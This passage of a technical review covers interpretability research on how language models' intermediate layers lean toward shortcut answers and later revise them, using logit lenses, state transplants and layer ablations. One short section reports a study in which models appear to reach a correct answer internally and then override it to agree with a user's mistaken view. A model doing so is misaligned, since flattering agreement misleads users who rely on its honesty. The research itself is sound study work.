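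That could be a serious problem for conflict items. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that declares today to be "opposite day", which changes how the model has to process everything else. A word like "not" does the same on a smaller scale. So the lens may be weak on the kind of computation that overturns a cue. However, they tested their predictions about what the lens detects using small artificial models, not questions of this type.

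### Moving a hidden state into another prompt

A lens can pick up information that the model never uses. To find out what a hidden state does, a researcher can insert it elsewhere in a computation and let the model continue from there. Deng's version follows Patchscopes, a method that Barez and colleagues describe.

The researcher runs the model on the original question and copies the hidden state at one layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on a second, unrelated prompt, overwrites the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the copy, and lets the remaining layers finish the pass. One suitable prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the copy replaces the hidden state at the question mark. Because the pattern leads the model to repeat the item at that position, the model tends to put the contents of the copied state into words.

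The second prompt mentions neither the car nor the distance. If the model outputs "walk" with the copied state, but not with a state copied from the gift-card question, then something in the first state caused the answer. This is stronger evidence than a lens can provide, because the model's own layers have processed the state. Deng ran this check on all 278 question pairs in 12 Qwen2.5 models and reports that states from the middle layers pushed the output towards the wrong token.

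Transplantation also separates the state from the text that later layers would normally use. In the original question, attention in layer 20 could still bring in the fact that the car is dirty, but the second prompt lacks that fact. A wrong answer after the move therefore shows what the state contained when the researcher copied it, but not that the model might have given that answer to the original question.

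The method can also understate an effect. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting a state from elsewhere can put the model into a condition it never encountered in training, which may distort or lose part of what the state held. A weak effect is therefore less informative than a strong one.

### Change of mind and time to decision

Once there is a reading for each layer, a study needs a rule for turning the whole series into a number. Hu and colleagues start from the gap between the right answer and the shortcut answer, which is the logarithm of their odds. They read it with the logit lens, using only the first token of each answer. Suppose a model with eight layers gives these values:

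| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The two answers start out equally probable. At layer 4 the shortcut answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the right one (e to the power 2.0), and at the end the right answer is about 8.2 times as probable as the shortcut. The gap compares only these two answers, so both could have a probability below one in a thousand at layer 4 while some unrelated token is much more probable.

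*Change of mind* (CoM) measures how far the model came back from its strongest preference for the shortcut answer. Let m be the lowest gap at any layer. Then

CoM = 0 if m is zero or more

CoM = min(0, final gap) − m if m is negative

Here m is −2.0 and the final gap is 2.1. The smaller of 0 and 2.1 is 0, so CoM = 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. Taking the smaller value keeps CoM from rising further when a model ends up very confident in the right answer.

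*Time to decision* (TTD) is the first layer from which the right answer stays tied or ahead through the final layer. In the example, the gap is last negative at layer 5, so TTD is 6.

The definition of TTD in the May 2025 version of the paper must contain a slip. It takes the *maximum* of the layers from which the gap never drops below zero again. In the example, layers 6, 7 and 8 qualify, so the maximum is 8. The last layer always qualifies when the final answer is right, and the paper also sets TTD to the last layer if the model never comes to favor the right answer, so as printed the measure would have the same value for every question. But Hu and colleagues report that TTD differs between sets of questions, so they must have computed the minimum, which is 6 in the example.

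CoM and TTD pick up different things, as some other invented series for the same eight layers show:

| Gap at layers 1 to 8 | CoM | TTD |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.5, −1.2, −2.0, −0.8, 0.6, 1.5, 2.1 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0, −0.5, −1.2, −2.0, −1.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.7 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the two answers are nearly tied until the last layer, so TTD is as late as it can be even though the model never strongly favoured the shortcut. In the third row, the model still gives the shortcut answer, but CoM is 1.3 because the model's preference for that answer weakened. A positive CoM is therefore not enough to establish a revision without also checking the final answer.

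TTD can also differ from the commitment point. If a model's top answer is the incorrect "Chicago" from layer 2 onward, its commitment point is early, but its TTD is the last layer because the correct answer never ranks first.

CoM has another weakness because it uses the lowest value. If the gap fluctuates around zero in the early layers, it will probably dip below zero in one of them, and CoM will be positive without any real preference for the shortcut. A model with 80 layers has more chances to produce such a dip than a model with 12. Control items help because they should show the same fluctuation.

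Hu and colleagues also use measures that depend less on a single layer. One adds up all the negative gaps, which gives 0.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 4.5 in the first example, compared with 4.2 for the positive ones. This sum grows when the shortcut answer leads for longer, so it fits better than CoM with the requirement that a revision be lasting. Another measure finds where the gap rises fastest, which in the example is between layers 5 and 6, where it rises by 1.4.

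These measures should all be calculated for each question before averaging. If the gap for one question is −2 at layer 3 and 2 at layer 5, and the gap for another is 2 at layer 3 and −2 at layer 5, their average is 0 at both layers.

### Comparing a question with its negation

Deng measures something different, which is easily mistaken for a measure of shortcuts. It uses 278 pairs of contexts. The two contexts in each pair have the same two candidate answers and differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. Of these pairs, 200 flip a value, 48 contain an explicit negation, and 30 concern permission.

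For example, one context might say "The shop is open" and the other "The shop is not open", each followed by the question whether Ana can buy bread there now. The candidates are "yes" and "no". At each layer, Deng computes a margin for each context:

margin = score("yes") − score("no")

This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because softmax divides both answers by the same total. The *difference-in-differences* (DiD) is then

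DiD = margin in the first context − margin in the second context

A model that handles the word "not" correctly should have a higher margin for the open shop, so its DiD should be positive. With some invented numbers, the possibilities look like this:

| | Margin, "open" | Margin, "not open" | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, both answers right | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle layer that ignores "not" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
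| Middle layer that responds to "not" the wrong way | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |

The row that ignores "not" is what a shortcut would look like. The word "open" suggests "yes", and the model follows it in both contexts, so it gets the closed shop wrong. Its DiD is 0 because the two margins are equal. The DiD is negative only when the model leans *more* towards "yes" when the shop is not open than when it is, and simply following the cue can't cause that. A negative DiD means that the added word moved the answer in the wrong direction.

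Deng calls this a *wrong-dip*. As terms are used here, it is evidence of an early wrong response, but not that a shortcut answer caused it. Finding a shortcut in these questions would require looking at the margin for the "not open" context by itself.

DiD removes preferences that have nothing to do with the question. If a layer adds 2 to the score for "yes" in every context because the word is common, the margins in the last row become 2.4 and 3.6, and the difference is still −1.2. But DiD can be high even when one of the answers is wrong. Margins of 4 and 1 give a DiD of 3, although the model answers "yes" in both contexts.

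Deng summarizes each series with two numbers. One is the deepest dip between 25 and 90% of the way through the layers, a window that leaves out the noisy start and the end. The other is the last depth at which the sign of the DiD disagrees with its sign at the final layer. If the eight gaps from the earlier example were DiD values, the dip would be 2.0 and the last disagreement would be at layer 5, or 0.625 of the depth. TTD for the same series is 6, because TTD is the first layer of lasting agreement.

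Both of Deng's numbers use the model's final DiD as the reference, so "wrong" means opposite to where the model ended up. This makes little difference in Deng's main experiments, where the models got at least 97% of the pairs right. But if a weaker model ended on the wrong answer, a brief move towards the correct one could count as a wrong-dip.

### Common words, shared tokens and a false dip

The effect of word frequency is harder to remove from the gap that Hu and colleagues use. If frequency alone puts "Chicago" 1.5 above "Springfield" in some layer, the gap is −1.5 before the model has used any information about Illinois.

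Control items remove this effect only if they contain the same imbalance, and some in the study probably don't. One control item for the capitals pairs Paris with Marseille, where the right answer is presumably the more common word, whereas for Illinois it is the less common one. Similarly, in the animal questions, a whale is a conflict item because "mammal" is right and "fish" is tempting, while a salmon is a control item with the two words swapped. If early layers favor "fish" because it is common, the whale item will show a dip and the salmon item won't, even without any association between whales and fish.

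A general preference for one answer word is less of a problem in the questions about gender and professions. Each profession appears with both cues, as in "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother" and "The carpenter is somebody's grandfather", and the model has to continue with "woman" or "man". A general preference for "man" would make the conflict item harder for carpenters but easier for a profession that people associate with women, so much of the effect should cancel over a mixed set of professions. Another safeguard would be to measure the gap between the two city names after a prompt that doesn't mention Illinois, and subtract it from the gap measured after the original prompt.

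The gap can also be misleading because it compares only first tokens. If the candidates are "New York" and "New Orleans", both are likely to start with the token "New", so the gap is 0 at every layer regardless of which the model favors. Different first tokens can still mislead if one of them begins many other names. The probability of "San", for example, includes the probabilities of San Diego, San Francisco and San Antonio. Researchers can choose single-token candidates. In some tests with longer answers, Deng instead added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option and compared the sums across the two contexts, which canceled the penalty for longer options.

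None of these precautions solves the problem of a hidden state in the wrong format. In Llama, Deng measured a wrong-dip of 0.72 with the logit lens, but only 0.023 after transplanting the hidden states into a neutral prompt. The figures come from different procedures, so the ratio of about 30 isn't an exact measure of the lens's error, and part of the drop could come from information lost in the transplant. But a dip that nearly disappears when the model's own layers process the state is poor evidence that the model ever favored the wrong answer. Deng uses only the transplantation results to compare families of models.

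The same caution applies to any claim based only on the logit lens that one model family revises its answers more than another. Comparing matched questions within a single model is safer, because both readings use the same layer and output matrix and should share much of the resulting distortion.

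## Changes of answer from layer to layer

When measured with the tuned lens, the top-ranked token after the first layer is usually a very common one. For *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Akshat Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and had four models predict the next token. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. At every layer, the researchers recorded the top-ranked token and how common it is in Wikipedia.

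In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, but those ten tokens made up only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the top prediction after the first layer was a token outside the hundred most frequent, it almost always changed.

Gupta and colleagues base their "Guess-then-Refine" account on these figures. Before the middle layers run, the model cannot yet use much of its factual knowledge, which is stored there. A common word is therefore the best guess, since the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. *interpreting GPT* had noted a similar progression but did not measure how often the guesses change.

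### Common words and the choice of lens

Calling "the" a guess assumes that the model itself favors that word at that stage, but the preference might come from the lens. If the hidden state after layer 1 held no information about the next token, training would push the tuned lens to give every token its average probability in the model's final output, and a common word would always rank first.

The logit lens, which needs no training, gives the opposite result. Using it, Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the lens decoding early states badly. Nearly the whole vocabulary is outside the top thousand, so meaningless readings would usually be tokens from that group. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) supports this explanation. It reports that the logit lens gives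 certain tokens too much probability until the very end of the network. In two of the models tested, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

Gupta and colleagues also checked the tuned lens by comparing each token's average probability in the early layers with its average in the final output, and the two matched. But a lens that didn't use the hidden state and always returned the average output would also match perfectly. In a second, better check, they retrained the lens while cutting the influence of the token "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

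Even this result may have another explanation. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction, tied to the output matrix, that corresponds to word frequency. When a state moves along such a direction, common words should all gain together. A lens that learns to raise other frequent tokens could therefore raise "the" as well, even if "the" itself counted for little or nothing in training.

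An experiment in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests how much of a reading can come from the lens itself. The researchers applied a tuned lens to the input token vectors after the model had looked them up but before any layer had run. The lens's readings still had a correlation above 0.90 with predictions based only on which word tends to follow which. The paper concludes that the logit lens misses many intermediate predictions, that the tuned lens may find some that aren't there, and that "intermediate prediction" still lacks a clear definition.

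The 75% figure therefore describes what a trained lens can extract from a first-layer state, and only possibly what the model favors.

Predictions read from later layers are more accurate. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The lens ranked the actual next token first 9.0% of the time after the first layer, 24.6% after the eighth and 39.0% after the last. In one example, "moon" overtook "planet" in the eleventh layer.

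The model also sometimes dropped the right token after ranking it first. The right token ranked first after at least one layer in 47% of cases, but in only 39% at the end. Some of these losses may be harmful revisions. Others may be brief switches, or correct guesses that came from the lens.

### Collecting the options before choosing

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, each with four solved examples in the prompt. One was MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with options A to D. In another, the models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative in tone. The researchers tracked the average rank of each option from layer to layer.

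In the first half of the layers, all the valid options rose to the top ranks together, and the models selected one in the second half. On this account, "true" and "false" would both rise in a true/false question before the model selected one.

On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading answer letter kept changing from layer to layer, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the tone task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. This lead is a default, since the model favours "positive" whatever the text is like, but on a negative text it would look like a shortcut that the last layer overturned. Control items would reveal the default, because "positive" should lead on them too.

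A transplant experiment supports the two phases without relying on a lens. Gupta and colleagues copied the hidden state at the answer position of a tone question into the same layer of an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The tuned lens placed this change at about the right layer in three of the four models but failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" was among the leading words although it wasn't an option.

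By the changeover, the state holds a set of candidate answers. The experiment doesn't show that one candidate replaced another, and the tasks weren't designed to include cues that point to a wrong answer.

### Capitals, whales and syllogisms

The first direct test was a small exploratory study, *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024). Hu and Franke used cognitive reflection questions written by Hagendorff and colleagues, and added statements about personality or about physical or social circumstances to the prompt. These statements were meant to encourage deeper or shallower thinking, and they appeared to shift the models' preferences. The logit lens showed the tempting answer ahead in the early layers even when the model ended on the right one. Hu and Franke called this evidence suggestive.

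Hu and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 18 text models from six families, ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 405B, with 405 billion. They used only *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants, because further training can move probability to words unrelated to either answer.

| Questions | Conflict items | Control items | Example of a conflict item |
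|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 42 | 20 | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago |
| Animals | 6 | 13 | Whale: mammal, not fish |
| Gender and professions | 40 | 40 | A carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, not man |
| Syllogisms | 48 | 144 | A valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion: valid, not invalid |

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Two thirds of the control syllogisms used invented words, as in "All ing are phrite", so that no belief could interfere. Some prompts about capitals consisted only of an opening such as "The capital of Illinois is", while others named both cities first, in each order.

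Change of mind (CoM) measures the retreat from the shortcut answer, and time to decision (TTD) is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. Both were generally higher on conflict items than on control items. For the capitals and the animals, the shortcut answer had a stronger lead at some point and the right answer took a lasting lead later, as expected if the model overturns an initial shortcut.

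CoM was the exception on the gender questions and the syllogisms. On conflict items, the right answer still tended to come out ahead in later layers, but the swing away from the wrong answer was no larger. This fits gradual sharpening better, where a misleading cue delays the right answer but the wrong answer does not take a clear lead.

One possible reason is that a simple word association can also lead to the right answer. In the carpenter question, "carpenter" is associated with "man", but "grandmother" is at least as closely associated with "woman". In the syllogisms, the two candidate answers are always "valid" and "invalid". A general preference for one of these words in the middle layers would raise CoM on both conflict and control items, and could hide a smaller effect of belief.

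The positive results also have weaknesses. There are only six conflict items about animals. The number of tokens in a name may affect the results for capitals, as Gupta and colleagues found it did when their models recalled facts correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, a single-token answer first became the top prediction around layer 15, and the first token of a longer answer around layer 25. In Llama3-8B, this happened at layers 20 and 25, respectively.

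Large cities are often in the news, so their names are probably more likely to be single tokens than the names of small capitals such as Harrisburg. If so, the capital would become the top answer at a later layer on many conflict items even if the largest city had no influence. Like the effect of word frequency, this effect can remain after comparison with control items. Matching conflict and control items for the number of tokens would settle whether it explains the delay.

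### Why mid-sized models switch

Of the three models compared on capitals in the first section, only the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B switched from the largest city to the capital. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern across all 18 models, in which medium-sized models had the highest CoM.

Part of this follows from the formula. CoM is zero when the shortcut answer never leads, and also when its lead is greatest at the last layer, because no later layer can reduce it. Only models between these two extremes can score high.

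GPT-2 plausibly has only a weak link between Illinois and Springfield, which never outweighs the link between Illinois and Chicago. OLMo-2 13B may have a stronger link to Springfield that takes effect only in later layers. In Llama-3.1 405B, that link may be strong enough, or act early enough, to keep "Chicago" from ever leading. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to compare capitals that the same model recalls with more and less certainty.

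However, the mid-sized models also had a higher CoM on the control items, where no shortcut answer competes. Something other than a competing shortcut must therefore raise the score, such as near-ties in the early layers or states that the logit lens decodes badly. The evidence for shortcuts is the difference in CoM between conflict and control items, not the high score of mid-sized models.

TTD changes more simply with model size. The largest models settled on the right answer earlier for both types of item, and the delay on conflict items was smaller in larger models.

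The models also differ in how much text they were trained on, not only in size. Three of the six smallest are versions of GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while the Llama-3.1 models were trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on as much text as the Llama-3.1 models might name state capitals correctly and behave more like a medium-sized one.

### Predicting typing, clicking and mouse paths

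People also hesitate over these questions, and Hu and colleagues tested whether the way a model's answer changes from layer to layer predicts where they do. They recorded each keystroke as 56 people typed the names of capitals, and had 41 others choose between two cities. For the animals, they used an earlier study in which 108 people moved a cursor to the correct category. A cursor path that bends towards "fish" on its way to "mammal" shows competition between the two answers. People's judgments of the syllogisms came from another earlier study.

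For each measure of human behavior, they first fitted a regression that used only the model's final output, namely its uncertainty and the probability, rank and lead of the right answer. They then added one measure of the path through the layers, such as CoM. In many cases the data supported the larger regression over the smaller one, including when the smaller one used the middle layer instead of the last.

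On average, a model's confidence in the right answer better explained whether people got an item right, and its uncertainty better explained their response times, typing and mouse paths. Larger models predicted people's behavior better on syllogisms and on the choice between two cities, but worse on the animals.

It's hard to say how strong this is. The 18 models, 14 measures of the path and 16 measures of human behavior make about 4,000 combinations. Many explained almost none of the variation, and some would have helped explain it by chance.

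The data on capitals are also limited because people answered only the conflict items. They can show that people and models find the same capitals hard, but not that both slow down when a shortcut competes with the right answer. An obscure capital may be hard for both simply because it is rare in what people read and in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues' published comparison between lenses also concerns these predictions, so it doesn't establish that the dip itself looks the same through a tuned lens.

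### An answer that arrives at one layer

Changes of answer look more abrupt when hidden states are read in a different way. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters about 2,256 facts, such as which country a person is a citizen of. Each of the 62 possible answers was right for many questions. For every layer, Rana averaged the hidden states at the last position of the prompt across all the questions that a model had given the same answer to, such as "Argentina".

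Rana then tested the averages on new questions about other people, towns and films. Rana counted an answer as readable at a layer if the question's state there was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of readable answers jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later reached 94%. The other three models had a similar jump between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers.

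In the first half of the network, before the jump, 20 to 55% of answers were readable, compared with 6 to 8% when Rana shuffled the answers and 11 to 18% from the spelling of the question alone. But this weak trace didn't grow as the jump approached. It may reflect what a model associates with a name before it has retrieved the fact.

Rana also tested whether the models use these positions. If a model answered "Chile" when the right answer was "Argentina", for example, Rana shifted the model's state by the difference between the two averages and let the model continue. Before the jump, such shifts corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. At 90% of the depth, they corrected 83 to 97%, while random shifts of the same size produced the right answer in only 2 to 4% of cases.

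Shifts at early layers are smaller because the averages lie closer together there, but their size doesn't explain why they correct so few wrong answers. In the smallest model, an early shift of 44% of the state's usual length corrected at most 4% of wrong answers, while a shift of 17% at the layer of the jump corrected 36%.

These results don't exactly fit any of the three accounts from the first section. The trace is too weak and changes too little for gradual sharpening, and the jump comes too late for early settlement. An overturned shortcut is still possible, because the questions weren't conflict items and the readings only record whether a state is closest to the final answer. Just before the jump, about two thirds of the states were closest to some other answer. For a Brazilian with a Japanese name, that answer could well be the shortcut, Japan.

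Another result suggests that candidates often compete at the jump instead of appearing one after another. In the three larger models, 52 to 60% of the wrong answers were near misses, where the model chose the right option when given the question as multiple choice. In these cases, the average for the right answer was typically the closest or second closest to the state at the layer of the jump. Otherwise it typically ranked between fourth and eighth.

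*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports something similar for prompts whose worked examples don't all follow the same rule. According to the logit lens, the correct and corrupted rules both had almost no probability in the early layers and gained it together in the late ones, so they competed without either leading early. But the examples in the prompt support both rules, so it isn't clear that either is the shortcut.

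### Refinement in the second half

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked what the later layers are for. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle layer, the amount each layer adds, relative to the state it receives, drops sharply. From about the same point, the logit lens output moves towards the model's final output, and its top five tokens increasingly match the final top five.

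Csordás and colleagues also left out one layer at a time. When they left out a layer from the second half of the model, the later layers did much the same as before, but the prediction of the current token got worse. When they left that layer out only for the earlier tokens in a text, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half makes small, largely independent adjustments to the probabilities of the next token.

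Even a small adjustment in the late layers can change the answer if two candidates are close. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 40% and "Springfield" 38% at layer 50, and the figures are 37% and 41% at the final layer. The distribution has hardly changed, but the answer has gone from wrong to right. The overlap in the top five tokens is even less sensitive, since it may be complete even when the two cities swap places.

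Conversely, a large change in the gap barely affects the distribution when both cities are improbable. Csordás and colleagues averaged over ordinary tokens in solved problems, few of which are likely to involve a tempting wrong answer. Their finding describes what late layers usually do, and a revision on a few conflict items would barely change the average.

Another of their results appears to contradict the later TTD on conflict items, but it uses a different measure. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty, and questions that require linking different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. Harder problems didn't rely more on the later layers. This measure shows which layers influence the tokens that follow, whereas TTD records when one answer passes another at a single position. Each layer can have its usual influence on the Illinois question, and "Springfield"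 can still take longer to pass the competing answer than "Paris" does.

The disagreement with Gupta and colleagues is more substantial. They found that when the final prediction was a word such as "the" or "of", it first ranked highest around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. They concluded that models use more depth for harder predictions, whereas Csordás and colleagues conclude that models run much the same computation whatever the difficulty. The measurements are compatible, because a word can rank highest at layer 5 while the remaining layers continue as usual. An early top ranking is therefore not enough to show that easy words need fewer layers, and for many nouns and verbs the lens can't identify the word that early.

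Csordás and colleagues also matched the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Each layer corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This counts against the idea that the largest models give the right capital because their extra layers add a new kind of check. Better recall of the capital would explain the size pattern without any check.

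The main open question is whether the early lean towards "Chicago" is a decision that the model later corrects. Rana suggests, without having tested it, that an answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. If the same happens with capitals, "Chicago" could lead in the middle layers only because the hidden state already reflects Illinois but not yet its capital. The model would then be filling in a missing fact rather than correcting a decision.

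Rana's method could help to separate the two. The averages for "Chicago" and "Springfield" could come from unrelated questions, such as where people were born or where companies have their headquarters. If the model's state on the Illinois question were close to the "Chicago" average before the jump, the early lean would be more than a product of the logit lens. If shifting the state away from "Chicago" at that stage also changed how soon or how often the model reached "Springfield", the lean would be part of how the model computes its answer.

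## What the late layers do to an early answer

If the late layers reverse an early leaning toward one answer, weakening those layers should restore it. Deng tested this in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the pairs of contexts that differ in a word such as "not" and 200 new pairs that swap who does what to whom ("The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse"). Deng looked for wrong-dips, which are stretches of middle layers where the changed word moves the answer in the wrong direction. Swapped roles produced deeper dips than words such as "not". In the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the dip measured by transplanting hidden states was 0.47 for swapped roles and 0.16 for words such as "not".

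### Switching off the last layers

Deng weakened the last 15% of the layers by multiplying the vectors they add to the hidden state by 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Even at 0, the 7B model's accuracy on the "not" pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But among the third of the pairs with the deepest dips in the undamaged model, 11.0% flipped, compared with none in the third with the shallowest. For swapped roles, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%, and in Llama-3-8B they were 6.7% and 0%.

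The late layers keep some answers right, but even among the role pairs with the deepest dips, about seven in ten didn't need those layers.

The test is also less independent of the dip than it looks. If the last 15% of the layers add nothing, the model's output is what the logit lens shows 85% of the way through. The size of the dips suggests that Deng sorted the pairs by logit-lens readings, which covered 25 to 90% of the depth. If so, a pair that flips when those layers add nothing must have a dip at the 85% mark, and a pair without a dip can't flip. The result confirms that the last layers change the reading, but not that the earlier reading was an answer the model had settled on.

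The Llama results add to this doubt. The logit lens greatly overstates Llama's dip, yet when Deng removed a block of late layers from Llama-3-8B, the pairs that failed had an average dip of 1.94, compared with 0.62 for the rest. A misreading by the lens shouldn't predict the model's answers, unless removing the layers simply turns that misreading into the output.

### Compression and rounding

Compressing the late layers is a better test, because every layer still runs. Deng replaced weight matrices in the late feed-forward layers with approximations that keep only their strongest patterns. In the smaller Qwen2.5 models, pairs with deep dips were three to seven times as likely to flip as pairs with shallow ones. In the 7B base model, the pairs that failed had an average dip of 0.99, compared with 0.48 for the others.

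*Quantization* instead shrinks a model by rounding every weight to a few bits. Rounding to three bits cut the same 7B model's accuracy to 46%. This produced many failures, but the depth of the dip had essentially no correlation with them. A gentler form of rounding caused few failures, and the size of the final lead predicted them better than the depth of the dip did.

This contrast is the most useful part of the study because rounding should also have affected pairs with deep dips more if they were just fragile. But if late layers rescue these answers, as Deng proposes, damage to the middle layers should not affect them more than other pairs. It had no clearly greater effect on them in the small models, but in the 7B and 8B models, pairs with deep dips failed more often when Deng removed half of the feed-forward channels in middle layers. The paper then widens its claim to structural damage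 in general, which fits the data but is no longer specific to the late layers.

### Training the dip away

Models that give the same answers can reach them by different paths. In Deng's transplants, the Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions had deeper dips than the base models, by 0.14 at 3B and 0.18 at 32B, though not at the two smallest sizes. The dip also deepened by 0.06 in Mistral-7B, but it shrank by 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. Qwen3-8B showed a similar decrease that could be chance. Something in how Qwen2.5 was trained probably deepens the dip, but it can't be identified from this study.

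Deng also fine-tuned models on the same data in two ways. One method trained only the final answer, and the other added a penalty whenever the logit lens favored the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the model's depth. The table shows the dips in transplanted states, which the penalty didn't target directly.

| | Before | Final answer only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
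| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% and 70% in the two Qwen models, while accuracy on new pairs stayed at or near 100%. The models therefore don't have to lean toward the wrong answer before reaching the right one. Training on the final answer alone deepened the dip in both Qwen models, but this change would not have been visible from the answers.

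After Deng compressed the middle layers of the 7B model, accuracy averaged 94.3% with the penalty and 87.2% without it across three training runs. The difference was statistically clear in two of the runs.

All of this comes from a single-author preprint, and most of the other results rest on one training run. The core items are short and tightly controlled. Deng also tested 96 pairs that were more natural, where the models had to write out their answers. Accuracy on these before any damage was only 69% for Qwen-7B and 54% for Llama-8B, and the dip no longer clearly predicted failures. It predicted them clearly again when Deng compared the probabilities of whole answer phrases instead. The findings need independent replication before anyone relies on the dip to decide how to compress a model.

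### Right answers lost after false examples

Late computation can also make an answer worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested 11 models on prompts with up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so that all positive reviews were labelled "negative" and all negative reviews "positive".

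In the early layers, the logit lens showed similar accuracy after correct and false examples. The two accuracies then diverged abruptly. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the tasks. From there on, accuracy rose after correct examples and fell after false ones.

Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of the model after layer 16. These are GPT-J's average accuracies on 14 tasks:

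| Removed after layer 16 | After false examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late layers raised the model's accuracy after false examples by ten percentage points. On at least one question in ten, the model must therefore have favored the right answer at layer 16 and the wrong one at the end, so these revisions were harmful. Nearly all of the gain came from removing attention. GPT-J showed the effect most clearly. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than a point, and removing only the attention didn't raise it at all.

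Each layer's attention part has several *heads*, which can attend to different earlier positions. Halawi and colleagues searched for heads that attend to the labels of similar examples. If the prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as sports and then asks about "beet", such a head attends to "sport" and raises its probability. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct examples on average. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers found the five heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, but removing them also helped on average across the 14 real tasks, so the heads seem to copy labels quite generally.

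Copying the labels may not be a mistake, since someone who sees 40 reviews with reversed labels could reasonably conclude that the task is to reverse them. The early answer here reflects the ordinary association between a cheerful review and the word "positive", which is the kind of association that would be a shortcut in another setting. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels of one task with "A" and "B", which have no such association, stopping early did no better than guessing. The late heads add what the prompt demonstrates, and whether this improves the answer depends on whether the prompt should be followed.

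### Other late losses

A user's mistaken opinion can work like a false example. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares prompts on which a model gave in to the user with prompts on which it correctly disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens showed the largest difference between the two groups 73% of the way through the layers, and the difference then shrank by more than half. Mistral-7B showed a similar peak near the end, but Llama-3.1-70B showed none. The paper interprets the peak as a sign that the model reaches the right answer and then overrides it, but a difference between two averages can also shrink without any individual answer changing, for example if the last layers reduce all the scores.

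*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that, in counting tasks, a single feed-forward component 85 to 93% of the way through each model overwrote a correct number with a wrong one. Removing that component from one model changed the answer from 8 to 16 on some prompts and did not change it on others, but never produced the right answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the corresponding component moved the scores towards the right number for every count tested. A component can therefore help cause an error without being the only thing preventing the right answer.

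The evidence is weaker when only a trained classifier finds the early answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that classifiers could read the number of characters in a word from the hidden states of models that then miscounted, and that the last feed-forward part caused most of the error. But the models might never have used that information. Halawi and colleagues prefer the logit lens for this reason, because it at least reads the state along directions that the model uses for its output.

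### Stopping before the context takes over

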